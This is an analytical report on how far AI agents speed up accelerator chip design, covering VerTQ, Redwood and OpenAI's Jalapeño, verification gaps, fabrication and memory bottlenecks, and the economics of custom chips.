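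Checking VerTQ was harder than checking VerCore. Spike gives an exact answer for every instruction, but VerTQ rounds its numbers differently from the Python reference, so small differences were normal and any of them could have come from a bug. The agent had to trace each one to its cause. Most were reasonable trade-offs between accuracy and cost, but one came from a fault in the unit that computes exponentials, which used a polynomial approximation that was too inaccurate for some inputs. The agent replaced it with a fifth-degree polynomial. Krishna and colleagues acknowledge that unusually large input vectors may still produce bigger discrepancies.

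The test of the whole system was also small. The agent simulated all 36 layers of Qwen3-4B, but it had too few servers to use a context longer than 64 tokens, roughly two or three sentences. A block meant to compress long contexts needs to be tested on them. Krishna and colleagues suggest that an emulator or a server farm might allow 32,000 tokens. They also don't report running the design on a physical FPGA.

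VerTQ handles only part of inference, although it is called an inference accelerator. It manages the KV cache and computes attention, the step in which a model weighs earlier tokens, and leaves the rest of the model to another processor. The version with eight attention units has an estimated area of 5.7 square millimetres in TSMC's 16 nm process. Still, the agent had to make many more decisions for VerTQ than for VerCore, and it had no published chip to copy.

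VerTQ took 12 times as many tokens as VerCore and 6.7 times as long. Verification and timing took the most work, as they tend to for human teams. A single floating-point adder, another of the agent's designs, took about twice as many tokens as the VerCore processor, because most of the effort went into testing it on 918,000 cases. Krishna and colleagues say the main bottleneck is now human review of the agent's output. The only remedy they have found is for the designers to think through the main constraints before the run.

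### Redwood

Architect Labs announced Redwood in August 2026, two months after coming out of stealth with $24 million in funding. Redwood is an accelerator for robots, drones and other devices that have limited power and need quick responses to single requests. Two human architects wrote a high-level specification. According to the company's paper, *Redwood* (2026), its AI system then generated everything below that level in under two weeks: a performance model, the RTL, test environments, formal proofs, firmware and the programs that run on the chip.

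The two weeks exclude the time spent writing the specification, which can settle anywhere from very few of the design decisions to nearly all of them. Architect Labs says its team, which includes former Google and Intel staff, has more than 80 tape-outs between them. Engineers with that experience would have known, as with VerCore, which decisions not to leave to the AI.

The system brought every block to 95 percent test coverage, using commercial EDA tools, the company's own formal engine and hardware tests. A version called Redwood Nano runs Llama and Qwen models with several billion parameters on an AMD FPGA. This is more than Verkor showed with VerTQ, because a design that runs on a physical chip has to work with real memory, interfaces and software.

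When the architects changed the specification, the system verified the new design and had it running on the FPGA within 48 hours. That is impressive if the verification was thorough, but it is not comparable to a respin of a manufactured chip, because loading a new design onto an FPGA requires no masks or factory. The system saved time on redesign and checking.

Redwood's claimed performance is a projection. Buntz (2026) explains in *Startup Architect Labs says its AI-designed chip beats NVIDIA’s Jetson Orin Nano* that the company measured the design on the FPGA at 250 MHz and used the measurements to calibrate a model of the same design in Samsung's 8 nm process. It then compared the model with a real Jetson Orin Nano, a small Nvidia computer for robots whose chip is made in the same class of process. The projected Redwood has 1.75 times the throughput and uses about 47 percent less power.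 An FPGA can show how many clock cycles a task takes, but it predicts a custom chip's clock speed and power much less reliably because its gates and wires are so different.

Nvidia is also improving its rival chip. It had already raised the Orin Nano's peak performance from 40 to 67 trillion operations per second with a software update, nearly as large a step as Redwood's projected lead. In the week of Redwood's announcement, Nvidia announced a successor for the first half of 2027. Peddie's *Redwood tests AI-designed silicon* calls the Redwood project "a prototype and a projection", which seems right.

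*Redwood* also reports that a Qwen model running on the chip helped design the next version, and calls this an early step towards recursive self-improvement. A model small enough to run on this hardware is far weaker than the best available, so its contribution was probably modest.

### Why passing the tests does not prove a design correct

Coverage is the share of a design that its tests have exercised, counted in lines of code, branches taken or listed situations. Redwood's 95 percent coverage is close to where the slow work of verification usually begins. Even full coverage wouldn't prove that a chip works, because a test can exercise a line without detecting that its result is wrong. Coverage also can't include situations that nobody listed or reveal missing logic.

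*AIChipBench* describes a fault in AI accelerators that a short test can miss. When a cache has saved a value and must wait a few cycles because the next module is busy, a faulty design saves the same value again while it waits. The current token is still correct, and the extra entry does harm only when a later step reads it. In a small decoder built with this fault, the stored data are wrong from the second step, but the chosen token is not wrong until the sixth, so a test that compared only the first five tokens would pass the design.

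Agents make such mistakes often. *AIChipBench* accepts a design only after it has passed hidden tests as well as the ones the agent could see. When the researchers regraded 69 accepted designs on new sequences and conditions, 45 failed within the 32 steps the original tests had required. This is a concern for anyone relying on VerTQ, which manages this kind of stored data and whose largest test covered 64 tokens. When test feedback identified which stored value had first gone wrong, acceptance rose by 25 to 47 percentage points compared with feedback on outputs alone, and the agent time per accepted design fell from 13.4 hours to 6.5.

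Human supervision doesn't remove the problem. *AI-Assisted Design of a Post-Quantum Cryptographic Accelerator* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes how a developer and Claude models built an encryption accelerator on an FPGA over six months. The developer reviewed every piece of the agent's work before it went further, but a bug still got through. To sign a message, the circuit generates candidate signatures and rejects those that contain a number outside the permitted range. The memory was slightly too slow, so the circuit checked each group of 256 numbers before the last one or two had arrived. This mattered only when the sole out-of-range number was among the late ones, which first happened on a fifth candidate. The accelerator passed all the standard tests, which compare its output with known answers, and the team found the bug only by signing large numbers of random messages.

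Engineers can find out how much tests miss by inserting faults on purpose. In a follow-up project described in *From FIPS to FPGA with LLM Agents*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) used a program to change one random bit at a time in the circuit description of three modules. The existing tests caught 303 of 399 such faults, or 76 percent. Some of the missed faults had no effect on behaviour, so the tests caught between 80 and 93 percent of those that did. In the host software, the tests had caught all 402 agent-written faults, but the workflow required the agents to revise each test until it caught the faults.

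Other agents that review the design also miss flaws. Reviewers who looked at the entire design found one known flaw in only three of six sessions and another in only one. Reviewers assigned to single modules found every known flaw in all 54 sessions, but they caught flaws planted in the handling of secret keys in only 3 of 20. Formal checks caught all the planted flaws, although Park and colleagues had added one of the checks for the experiment.

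Agents can write formal proofs as well as tests. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes how one person, working evenings and weekends, directed a group of AI agents to produce a formally verified design and sent it for manufacture within five weeks. The design went on a shuttle, a production run in which many small designs share the cost of the masks. Earlier verified systems took expert teams years. A proof only shows that a design meets its written specification, so the chip can still fail if the specification is wrong or leaves out a case. A survey by Shen and colleagues identifies a similar gap, between a finite set of tests and what the designer intended, as the main weakness in how researchers evaluate AI-written hardware.

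A bug missed before tape-out may require new masks, and Krishna and colleagues put the cost of a set for TSMC's 2 nm process above $30 million. A working chip is therefore much stronger evidence than a coverage figure.

### Jalapeño

OpenAI has a working chip called Jalapeño. Its main die is roughly 800 square millimetres, about the largest that a lithography machine can print in one exposure, and TSMC makes it on a 3 nm process. The package also contains a separate communication chip and HBM4, the newest generation of high-bandwidth memory. Shilov (2026) observed in *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor* that the two companies disclosed little when they announced the chip. Most of the dates come from Shan and colleagues, whom OpenAI later invited to its laboratory to watch the chip run.

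| Date | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | OpenAI starts hiring the team | Shan and colleagues |
| About February 2025 | "Initial design" begins | Counting back nine months from tape-out |
| November 2025 | Tape-out | Shan and colleagues |
| About May 2026 | Chips reach the laboratory and bring-up begins | Three months before the August results |
| June 2026 | OpenAI says samples run at the intended speed and power | OpenAI |
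| August 2026 | First benchmark results, on the A0 stepping, with B0 already in the factory | Shan and colleagues |
| End of 2026 | Planned start of deployment | OpenAI |
| 2027 | Production grows, with most output late in the year | Shan and colleagues |

The phrase "nine months" refers to different periods in different places. The summary at the top of OpenAI's announcement gives nine months from design to production, but the text below gives nine months from initial design to tape-out. The design-to-production figure can't be right, since volume production had not begun when OpenAI published the announcement. Shan and colleagues also write of results nine months into the programme, but they count from tape-out to August 2026.

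OpenAI's nine months and the 16 months that Shan and colleagues count from the first hiring can both be true. A new team needs months to recruit people, choose a partner and decide what to build, and OpenAI may not count any of that as design. Nine months is the more relevant figure for a firm that already has a team, and 16 months for a newcomer making its first chip.

The chip produced in those nine months was also not the final version, B0, which is more efficient and makes it easier for engineers to record what the chip is doing while it runs. A team that plans on a second stepping can send the first one to the factory earlier, with more left to improve. An early tape-out may therefore reflect a decision about risk as well as fast engineering.

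### How much of the speed came from AI

In June, OpenAI credited the pace of Jalapeño's development to its engineers' joint design of hardware and software, Broadcom's expertise and the use of its own models for "parts of the design and optimization process". OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) gives AI a larger role, saying it enabled the team to reach tape-out in nine months. AI explored possible implementations, shortened the cycles of design, measurement and verification, and improved the arithmetic circuits. OpenAI doesn't say how much time any of this saved.

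The only figures for AI's contribution to the hardware are for area. OpenAI told Shan and colleagues that AI assistance made the vector units 8 percent smaller and the matrix engine 10 percent smaller, and that the AI-assisted blocks were also better in timing and power. If the vector units and matrix engine filled half the main die, for example, AI would have freed 4 to 5 percent of it. That is useful on a die that cannot get any bigger, and OpenAI says the team used the gains to fit in more computing power.

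The comparison, however, is with the initial versions of the same blocks. Engineers normally shrink a block several times before tape-out, and synthesis tools find some savings on their own, as they did with AlphaEvolve's change to the TPU. The extra saving from AI is the difference between the final block and the one the team would have reached in the same time without AI, and OpenAI has not published that figure.

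Shan and colleagues mention GPT-5.6 Sol as one of the models used to design Jalapeño, but OpenAI released that model in 2026, after the chip's November 2025 tape-out. OpenAI says that earlier generations of its models helped with design and bring-up, while its latest models help to program the chip. Jalapeño's hardware therefore shows what AI could contribute in 2025. Models have improved a great deal since then, so AI may contribute more to the next chip, even if it contributed little to this one.

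Jalapeño had other advantages that could explain much of the speed. Richard Ho, who leads OpenAI's hardware programme, previously worked on Google's TPU. Broadcom has implemented accelerators for other customers and could bring tested designs for networking and other standard functions. Shan and colleagues add that OpenAI spent heavily and made pragmatic choices. A rich and experienced team with a good partner might have been fast without AI, so the schedule doesn't show that AI speeds up chip design, although Shan and colleagues take it as evidence that it does.

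Meta and Microsoft started designing AI chips much earlier, but Shan and colleagues say the two firms' programmes have made little progress. Both firms can afford as much AI assistance as they like, so differences between teams seem large enough to outweigh the effect of AI in any single project.

In their first project, Park and colleagues logged 232 tasks, of which the agent completed 71.6 percent successfully. The rate was 77 to 85 percent for documentation, research and similar work, but only 50 to 53 percent for synthesis and bring-up, where failures often had causes in the physical hardware that the agent couldn't see. If Jalapeño followed the same pattern, AI helped OpenAI's architects and programmers more than it helped Broadcom's layout engineers. The logs for the second project record only 19 hours of human work over 15 weeks, which is a lower bound because it leaves out waiting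 and the work between tasks. Park and colleagues don't claim a speed-up, because nobody did the same job without AI.

No firm will design a large accelerator twice to measure the effect of AI, but cheaper comparisons are possible. Broadcom could compare the months it spent on Jalapeño's physical design with its records for chips of similar size. OpenAI could give similar blocks to engineers with and without its models and count the hours until each block passed the same tests. OpenAI is also well into developing a second-generation chip with Broadcom, using better models. That chip will inherit code, tests and software from Jalapeño, so its development should be faster even if AI contributes nothing. The blocks that engineers write from scratch would be fairer to compare.

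## How much sooner a chip arrives when design is faster

If AI halves the time it takes to design a chip, the chip still takes more than half as long to arrive, because the factory and everything after it run at the same speed as before. Engineers call this rule Amdahl's law, after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that extra processors speed up only the part of a program they can share. It applies just as well to a project whose stages follow one another. If design takes up a fraction p of the whole project and becomes a times as fast, the whole project becomes S times as fast:

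S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/a)

However large a gets, S can't exceed 1/(1 − p).

### Jalapeño's timeline with faster design

OpenAI's Jalapeño took about 16 months from the first hiring to tape-out in November 2025, and Shan and colleagues expect most of the output at the end of 2027, about 25 months after tape-out. Design therefore takes 16 of the 41 months, so p, design's share of the total, is 0.39. Halving design time would cut the total to 33 months, making the project 1.24 times as fast. If design took no time, the project would still take 25 months, which is 1.64 times as fast.

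How much sooner a chip arrives depends on the start and end dates used. OpenAI counts nine months of design instead of 16, and it plans to deploy the first chips by the end of 2026, about 13 months after tape-out.

| Design time counted | End point | Actual or planned total | With design time halved | With instant design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 months, from first hiring | Most output, end of 2027 | 41 months | 33 | 25 |
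| 9 months, from initial design | Most output, end of 2027 | 34 months | 29.5 | 25 |
| 16 months, from first hiring | First deployment, end of 2026 | 29 months | 21 | 13 |
| 9 months, from initial design | First deployment, end of 2026 | 22 months | 17.5 | 13 |

Faster design most helps a new team that only wants to get its first chips running. It does much less to bring forward the date when a new chip adds a lot to the world's computing power, and that date is usually what matters for policy.

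The table covers only further savings, because AI had already helped with Jalapeño. Estimating the savings so far requires guessing how long the design would have taken without AI. Futurum Group's *Jalapeño in Nine Months* says that 18 to 24 months from concept to tape-out is considered fast for a leading accelerator. At that pace, most of the output would have arrived 43 to 49 months after the initial design began, instead of 34. The design time would therefore be 50 to 63 percent shorter, but the chips would arrive only 21 to 31 percent sooner. This calculation assumes that AI made the entire difference, although Broadcom's experience probably accounts for a good part of it.

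The law also applies within the design stage. The Chinese investor newsletter 海外独角兽 (2026), in *RSI 的新闭环*, cites expert interviews that put RTL and functional verification at 12 to 14 months of a roughly two-year design. Start-ups promise to shorten this part. In Tom's Hardware's *Cognichip reveals how its new AI-assisted program can slash chip design times*, the company's product chief describes a system that writes and verifies the logic, with a cut "from months to days" claimed in the headline. Current agents are far from achieving such a cut on a whole accelerator. If they did, a two-year design would still take 10 to 12 months, and a project with 25 more months after tape-out would shrink from 49 months to between 35 and 37.

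The real saving would probably be smaller. Layout engineers start work before verification ends, so some of the months saved on verification would be spent waiting for the layout. Chip firms are also slow to adopt such tools. 海外独角兽 describes a typical trial in which fewer than ten engineers use an agent for a year to a year and a half before their employer decides whether to buy more.

### The factory and the queue for it

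Fabrication and packaging together take about four to six months, according to Culpium's *TSMC's N2 Node is Almost Booked Out for the Next Two Years*. Much of this time comes from the physical process, in which a wafer goes through its steps in order and each layer of wiring is built on the one below. In 2022, according to SemiAnalysis, TSMC told investors that wafers from its new 3 nm process would enter production in the second half of the year but bring in no revenue until early 2023 because they took so long to finish. Customers can ask for a "hot lot", which skips the queues between machines, but TSMC charges a large premium and doesn't guarantee one.

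Contracts also add a delay. Culpium reported in early 2026 that TSMC wants payment for capacity about six months before manufacturing starts, so customers commit up to a year before delivery. A firm that takes nine months to design a chip would have to pay for its wafers three months into the design. A firm that could design an accelerator in one month would have to pay five months before starting the design, or finish it and wait for manufacturing.

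The wait can be much longer at 2 nm, where TSMC had nearly sold out its large allotments for the next two years. This favours firms that already have big reservations over newcomers that design chips just as fast but have none. Nvidia, TSMC's largest customer in 2025, can presumably put a new chip into production slots it had booked for an older one on the same process.

TSMC is expanding quickly, but demand is growing faster. TrendForce's *TSMC 3nm Monthly Wafer Starts to Hit 180K by Early 4Q26* (2026) cites a report that 3 nm output could reach 180,000 wafers a month two to three months earlier than expected. It also lists planned TSMC 3 nm factories in Tainan for the first half of 2027 and in Japan for 2028. In October 2026, TSMC added another in Tainan for the first half of 2028 and moved its Arizona 3 nm factory forward to the third quarter of 2027, according to 张, in *台积电法说会*. TSMC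 still expects supply to be even tighter in 2027 than in 2026, reports 박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박*.

A new manufacturing process takes far longer to develop than any chip. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive C.C. Wei said that developing a process, building capacity for it and reaching high-volume production now takes five to seven years, and that "there are no shortcuts". TSMC's next full process generation, A14, is due for volume production in 2028, and customers are already taping out designs for it. A firm that finishes an A14 design before then will have to wait for the process.

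### Packaging and memory

The packaging shortage eased during 2025 as TSMC added capacity, according to Epoch AI, but by July 2026 packaging was scarce again. Wei told analysts that capacity was "so tight that now it limits my customers' growth", and welcomed a rival technology, EMIB-T, because it would meet some of the demand. Futurum Group expects competition with Google, Meta and other customers for these packaging lines to affect Jalapeño's deployment perhaps more than design did.

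High-bandwidth memory has its own development schedule. Memory makers send samples to the chip designer, who tests them with the accelerator before mass production begins. For HBM3E, the generation before HBM4, this took SK hynix seven months, from August 2023 to March 2024, according to TweakTown's *SK hynix supplies 'early' HBM4 samples, testing will take longer than HBM3E*. TweakTown expected HBM4 to take longer because it has twice as many connections and because the logic die at the bottom of the stack is made by a foundry for the first time.

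A late change by the accelerator's designer can make this worse. In the third quarter of 2025, Nvidia raised the speed it required of HBM4 for its Rubin accelerator to more than 11 gigabits per second per pin, and all three major suppliers had to modify their designs. According to TrendForce, as reported by the trade site I-Connect007, this change and strong demand for the older Blackwell chips had pushed HBM4 mass production back to the end of the first quarter of 2026 at the earliest. Shan and colleagues put the speed Nvidia gets in Rubin at 9.6 gigabits per second, so the stricter requirement may not have gained Nvidia much.

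Memory supply can also change an accelerator's design. TrendForce reported in August 2026 that Nvidia was putting less HBM on Rubin Ultra, Rubin's successor, because of tight supply through 2027 and doubts about the next memory generation, according to a summary on I-Connect007. AI could help by quickly working out which smaller memory configuration loses the least performance, but it can't produce the missing memory.

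### Bring-up, qualification and respins

AI can help most after tape-out, when engineers get the chip running in the laboratory and write software for it. OpenAI used its Codex agent to bring three open-weight models to high performance on Jalapeño within two months, though none of them was in the chip's original production plan. On selected parts of one model, the AI-written code ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as code by human experts. Shan and colleagues saw throughput more than double at some settings in less than two weeks. OpenAI also has a simulator that predicts the chip's measured performance to within 5 percent, so programmers can test much of this code without waiting for hardware.

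Qualification, which establishes that the chips will work reliably in volume, is harder to shorten. Jalapeño was still in qualification in August 2026, and OpenAI will collect reliability data with its data-centre partners until January. AI can read the results faster and choose better tests, but a thousand-hour endurance test still takes six weeks.

Nvidia's Rubin gives some idea of how fast an experienced firm can go from tape-out to first shipments. It taped out in October 2025, one month before Jalapeño, and its systems were starting to reach customers in late August 2026, when Nvidia described the platform as in full production. That took ten months, compared with the 13 that OpenAI plans for Jalapeño. The gap suggests that a newcomer can save a few months with practice, but Rubin's schedule suggests that about ten months is hard to beat at present, even for the market leader.

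A full respin can add more time than any of the laboratory work, because it requires another four to six months of fabrication and packaging on top of the redesign. Halving a nine-month design saves four and a half months. Preventing one full respin, which better verification might do, therefore saves about as much time as doubling the speed of design.

A team that finishes design four and a half months early gains no time if it lets through a serious bug, and agents' own tests miss many bugs. If faster design raised the chance of an extra full respin by 20 percentage points, the expected delay would be about one month, which leaves most of the saving, but an increase of 90 points would erase it. A firm can therefore save time by checking somewhat less thoroughly, but only within limits, and any extra respin also adds the cost of new masks.

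Some second versions of chips would still be worth making even if verification were perfect. For example, OpenAI would presumably have wanted Jalapeño's more efficient B0 stepping if A0 had had no faults.

### The increase to volume production

In OpenAI's schedule, the longest stretch after tape-out is the year between the first deployment and most of the output. Chip designers can help a little with this stretch. Jalapeño, for instance, can run with some faulty cores or memory channels switched off, so OpenAI can use dies it would otherwise discard. AI could help find more such measures. Beyond that, output depends on how many wafers, packages and memory stacks OpenAI has secured.

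How soon a chip enters use also depends on electricity. Shan and colleagues say that data-centre power limits OpenAI more than money or floor space does. TSMC checks on the construction of its customers' data centres before it commits capacity, because it doesn't want its chips to end up in storage.

If AI halved Jalapeño's 16-month design stage and prevented one full respin, saving about five more months, most of the output would arrive after about 28 months instead of 41. This assumes that OpenAI could bring forward its orders for wafers, packaging and memory by 13 months. In the present market it probably couldn't, so it would spend part of the time saved waiting for these supplies.

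### How often new chips come out

A firm that starts a new chip every year can release one every year, even if each takes more than three years. OpenAI already works this way. While it was qualifying Jalapeño in August 2026, its second generation was "deep in development" and the third was "taking shape".

Faster design can therefore increase the frequency of releases more than it shortens the wait for any one chip. Suppose a team takes 16 months to design a chip and starts the next one as soon as the last has taped out. If AI halves the design time, the team tapes out a chip every eight months instead of every 16, but each chip arrives only about a fifth sooner (in 33 months instead of 41). Amdahl's floor doesn't limit the frequency because one chip can be in the factory while the team designs another.

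Other things do limit how often a firm can produce a new chip. The firm needs enough people and equipment to bring up twice as many chips, and it has to pay for twice as many sets of masks. The team also learns less from each chip before it has to finish the next. If samples take six months to reach the laboratory, as Jalapeño's did, results from the previous chip come in when a 16-month design is a little over a third complete. An eight-month design would be three-quarters complete, and by then a flaw in the architecture would be expensive to correct.

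Shorter design also lets architects decide later what to build. 海外独角兽 notes that chip firms have to predict AI workloads years ahead, and that models sometimes need something else by the time a chip is ready. Halving Jalapeño's 16-month design would mean forecasting workloads 21 months before first deployment instead of 29. That is still a long time in AI, which is one reason to build a chip that can run many kinds of model.

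The established firms already release chips about once a year. Nvidia plans to follow Blackwell with Rubin in 2026 and Rubin Ultra in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *Micron teams up with TSMC to deliver HBM4E, targeted for 2027*. Google opened its sixth-generation TPU to all cloud customers in December 2024 and its seventh in November 2025. Amazon released Trainium2 in December 2024 and Trainium3 in December 2025. OpenAI has no regular release schedule yet, since it has not deployed its first chip or given a date for its second.

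These dates aren't perfectly comparable. Rubin Ultra builds on Rubin, so Nvidia doesn't start from scratch every year, and Google and Amazon can use chips internally before they rent them out. But all three companies reached yearly releases with chips designed largely before today's agents existed, presumably by running several teams at once. AI may let them keep that pace with fewer engineers, or produce more variants each year. Futurum Group suggests watching whether OpenAI's second chip takes less time than its first, which would be some evidence that Jalapeño's speed wasn't a one-off.

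More frequent releases would probably bring smaller improvements each time. Part of each generation's gain comes from the manufacturing process, and faster chip design wouldn't change TSMC's schedule for new processes. Wei expects A14 to be 10 to 15 percent faster than the 2 nm process at the same power, or to use 25 to 30 percent less power at the same speed. A firm that released two chips on the same process would have to improve the second one through architecture, memory or packaging.

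### How much the whole stock improves

Owners keep using their old accelerators when a new one comes out, so the computing power available to them improves much more slowly than the newest chip. Take an operator whose data centres have a fixed supply of power. If new chips do k times as much work per watt as the old ones, and the operator gives them a share s of the power, the whole stock does this many times as much work as before:

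(1 − s) + sk = 1 + s(k − 1)

OpenAI measured Jalapeño at 1.5 to 1.9 times the work per watt of Nvidia's Blackwell systems, depending on the model, and at about 1.7 times for DeepSeek R1. Shan and colleagues say the next deployment goal is 100 megawatts. Suppose an operator has 1,000 megawatts of Blackwell systems and replaces 100 megawatts of them with Jalapeño. Then s is 0.1, k is 1.7, and the whole stock does 1 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 1.07 times as much work, or 7 percent more.

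If AI-automated design made the new chip 10 percent more efficient, k would rise to 1.87 and the gain to 8.7 percent. If it brought the same 100 megawatts of chips forward by eight months, the operator would get 7 percent more work during those months, an extra amount equal to about 17 days of the old stock's work. Doubling the supply of new chips to 200 megawatts would raise the gain to 14 percent, but that takes more wafers, packaging and memory, which faster design doesn't provide.

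The example also makes the gain from Jalapeño look larger by comparing it with the older generation. An operator that could have filled the same 100 megawatts with Rubin gains only the difference between Jalapeño and Rubin. Shan and colleagues find that Jalapeño does more work than Rubin per megawatt but about the same amount per dollar. They expect Jalapeño's cost per unit of work to fall once OpenAI adds a software technique that Rubin's results already include.

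## Whether cheaper design leads to more specialised chips

Cheaper design will probably lead more firms to order custom chips, but those chips may be no more specialised than the ones already on sale. A custom chip is specialised only if it is designed to do some kinds of work better at the expense of others. For example, OpenAI's Jalapeño is a custom chip, but it can run almost any language model.

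Specialisation saves energy and area because designers can leave out hardware the chip doesn't need. A general-purpose processor must handle programs whose next step is hard to predict, so much of its area goes to caches that keep data close by. *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (Thompson and Spanuth, 2018) lists four kinds of calculation that suit a narrower chip: those that can run in parallel, arrive in a regular order, need few trips to memory or tolerate less precise numbers. Neural networks fit this description well. The Intel server processor in the paper's comparison does 28 calculations at once, and Nvidia's P100 GPU does 3,584. The GPU runs at about a third of the clock speed and needs at least six times as many cycles to reach its nearest cache. Even so, Nvidia measured GPUs running an early image-recognition network at more than 35 times the speed of ordinary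 processors.

An accelerator for language models has less to gain, because the GPUs it competes with already contain matrix units. Some savings remain, and *Maia 200* (Xu, Heddes and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Microsoft uses in its own inference chip. Software can work out nearly all of a language model's memory accesses before the model runs, so it can move data ahead of time into small memories beside the arithmetic units. Data then travel shorter distances, and the chip relies less on caches.

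### Generality as insurance

Architects have to predict AI workloads years ahead, so they add general features in case their predictions are wrong. *Redwood* argues that these features add overhead to every chip, and that new workloads may still run badly on it. If an AI system can design a chip in weeks, architects can wait until they know the workload and leave out the extra features.

However, design takes up only part of the risk period, because a chip also has to stay useful after it arrives. *Vision-centric generative AI models* (2026) reports that firms have historically found new hardware worthwhile only when they expected to use it for more than three years. For Jalapeño, 16 months of design, 13 months from tape-out to first deployment and three years of service would add up to 65 months. Halving the design time would cut the total to 57 months, and even instant design would leave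 49 months, about three-quarters of the original period.

The months saved could still be valuable. Shan and colleagues say that the ratio of input to output and cached tokens changed significantly as models moved from recalling knowledge to reasoning and then to acting as agents. An architect who could wait another 16 months might see such a change coming. Faster design should therefore make the hedge smaller, but it can't eliminate it while factories take months to make chips and owners keep them for years.

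### When a custom chip pays for itself

A custom chip pays when the number made exceeds the design cost divided by the saving per chip:

N > F / s

Here F is the design cost, and s is what the owner saves on each chip over its working life, including on electricity, compared with buying general accelerators to do the same work. If the design cost is $400 million, about the figure Krishna and colleagues give for a leading-edge chip, and the saving is $4,000 per chip, the firm breaks even at 100,000 chips. If AI cut the design cost to $100 million, the firm would break even at 25,000.

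Cheaper design makes little difference to the largest buyers. OpenAI plans to deploy its chips at gigawatt scale. Going by Shan and colleagues' figures, a set of 128 Jalapeños with its host computers draws roughly 160 kilowatts, so a gigawatt would power about 800,000 chips. OpenAI hasn't published what Jalapeño cost to design, but an illustrative $400 million would come to $500 per chip, and cutting that to $100 million would save $375 per chip. OpenAI would want its own chip either way. If it deployed only the first 100 megawatts, it would need just 80,000 chips, and a $400 million design would cost $5,000 per chip. Cheaper design matters most to a buyer who wants tens of thousands of chips, or to a large firm considering a second, narrower chip.

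Automation also leaves some of F in place. The firm still has to pay for masks, which cost more than $30 million a set at 2 nm, for licensed circuit blocks, and for package engineering and testing. Suppose these items make up $60 million of the $400 million. If AI removed 90 percent of the rest, F would fall to $94 million and the firm would break even at 23,500 chips. Even if AI removed all of the rest, the firm would need 15,000, and a respin with a full set of new masks would add 7,500.

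Minimum orders are a further obstacle, because a small buyer has little bargaining power with suppliers. About 60 dies of Jalapeño's size fit on a wafer. Even if half were defective, 25,000 chips would take only about 830 wafers, less than half a percent of the 180,000 that TSMC may soon start each month at 3 nm. Suppliers short of capacity have little reason to put such an order ahead of Nvidia's.

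An older manufacturing process lowers the threshold. Thompson and Spanuth put the fixed cost of a specialised chip in 2018 at about $80 million on a leading-edge process and $30 million on an older one. *Defying Moore* argues that specialised 12 nm chips can outperform 7 nm and 5 nm technology on deep-learning tasks at lower cost. That may hold for a narrow task, but a buyer short of electricity would care more about work per watt than the chip's price.

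The saving also shrinks over time, because general chips keep improving. Thompson and Spanuth note that performance per dollar rose 48 percent a year between 2000 and 2004 but less than 10 percent a year after 2008. At 48 percent a year, a general chip takes less than two years to catch up with a specialised one that is twice as good, and at 10 percent it takes more than seven. Thompson and Spanuth concluded that specialisation had become much more attractive, which is probably true for ordinary processors.

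AI accelerators are improving at closer to the old pace, or faster. Shan and colleagues put Nvidia's Rubin systems at 5.4 times the work per megawatt of an earlier Blackwell system. Small specialised chips also compete with fast-improving products. Architect Labs projects that Redwood will do 3.4 times as much work per watt as Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano. According to Buntz, Nvidia says the successor due in the first half of 2027 will need 40 percent less power for the same performance as today's best version. If both comparisons start from the same baseline, Redwood's lead will fall to about two times the work per watt, perhaps before the chip is manufactured.

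Finally, a large part of s may not come from specialisation. Shan and colleagues attribute some of Jalapeño's cost advantage to paying Broadcom's profit margin instead of Nvidia's higher one. A firm would save that money even if its own chip were as general as a GPU. Nvidia could also cut its prices, which would reduce the saving for everybody. Cheap design might lower the price of general chips by making firms' threats to build custom ones more credible.

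### Software as the second barrier

Many specialised chips have failed because they were too hard to program. Thompson and Spanuth give the example of IBM, Sony and Toshiba's Cell processor, whose first major use was in the PlayStation 3 in 2006. The line ended three years later, partly because the chip was so hard to program. GPUs were in nearly every computer, but few programmers used them for anything except graphics until languages such as Nvidia's CUDA made them easier to program.

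Much of the difficulty with an accelerator is in the kernels, the low-level programs that carry out operations such as attention. Some of Jalapeño's kernels have about 3,000 lines of hand-tuned code, and OpenAI says each new family of models still needs new ones. This used to be a strong reason to stay with Nvidia. A firm that saved $4,000 per chip could lose those savings by employing a large team of kernel programmers or waiting months to run a new model.

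AI has lowered this barrier a good deal. OpenAI's Codex agent brought three open-weight models to Jalapeño within two months. One of them, DeepSeek R1, uses a form of attention for which OpenAI had no kernel of its own, and Shan and colleagues report that Codex wrote one without help from the company's kernel engineers. They also found that all three models scored about as well on a mathematics test on Jalapeño as on Nvidia's chips, which makes serious errors in the code less likely.

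The AI-written code that ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as human experts' code covers only selected attention and mixture-of-experts blocks of GPT-OSS. A mixture-of-experts block sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks. The speedup for the whole model is smaller. For example, if those blocks took 60 percent of the running time and became 1.6 times as fast, the whole model would run about 1.3 times as fast. OpenAI doesn't say how long the experts spent on their versions.

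In *EdgeALM*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) offer some evidence from outside the large companies. They built an accelerator for audio language models, which take in and produce speech, on an FPGA in an ordinary desktop computer. Agents wrote its deployment software with no existing compiler or inference program to build on, and the system now runs more than 20 models. By comparison, the maintainers of vLLM took nearly a year from the first request to add support for one of these models, Kimi-Audio, and then only for understanding speech.

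These cases suggest that a small team can now write software for an unusual chip, though probably not software as dependable as Nvidia's. The research firm TechInsights (2026) still calls Jalapeño's immature software a weak point. Nvidia's engineers can use the same agents, so AI-written kernels may narrow the gap between Nvidia and its rivals without closing it.

### What Jalapeño's benchmarks show

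OpenAI tested Jalapeño on InferenceX, SemiAnalysis's public benchmark, against two versions of Nvidia's Blackwell systems, the GB200 and the newer GB300.

| Model | Nvidia system | Peak tokens per second per kilowatt, Jalapeño and Nvidia | Time to complete a request | Jalapeño's advantage at the Nvidia system's fastest speed per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | GB200 | 85,448 and 44,960 (1.9×) | 1.03 s and 1.80 s | 54× |
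| DeepSeek R1 | GB300 | 19,641 and 11,781 (1.7×) | 1.65 s and 5.99 s | 104× |
| Kimi K2.5 | GB300 | 18,195 and 11,862 (1.5×) | 1.56 s and 5.31 s | 56× |

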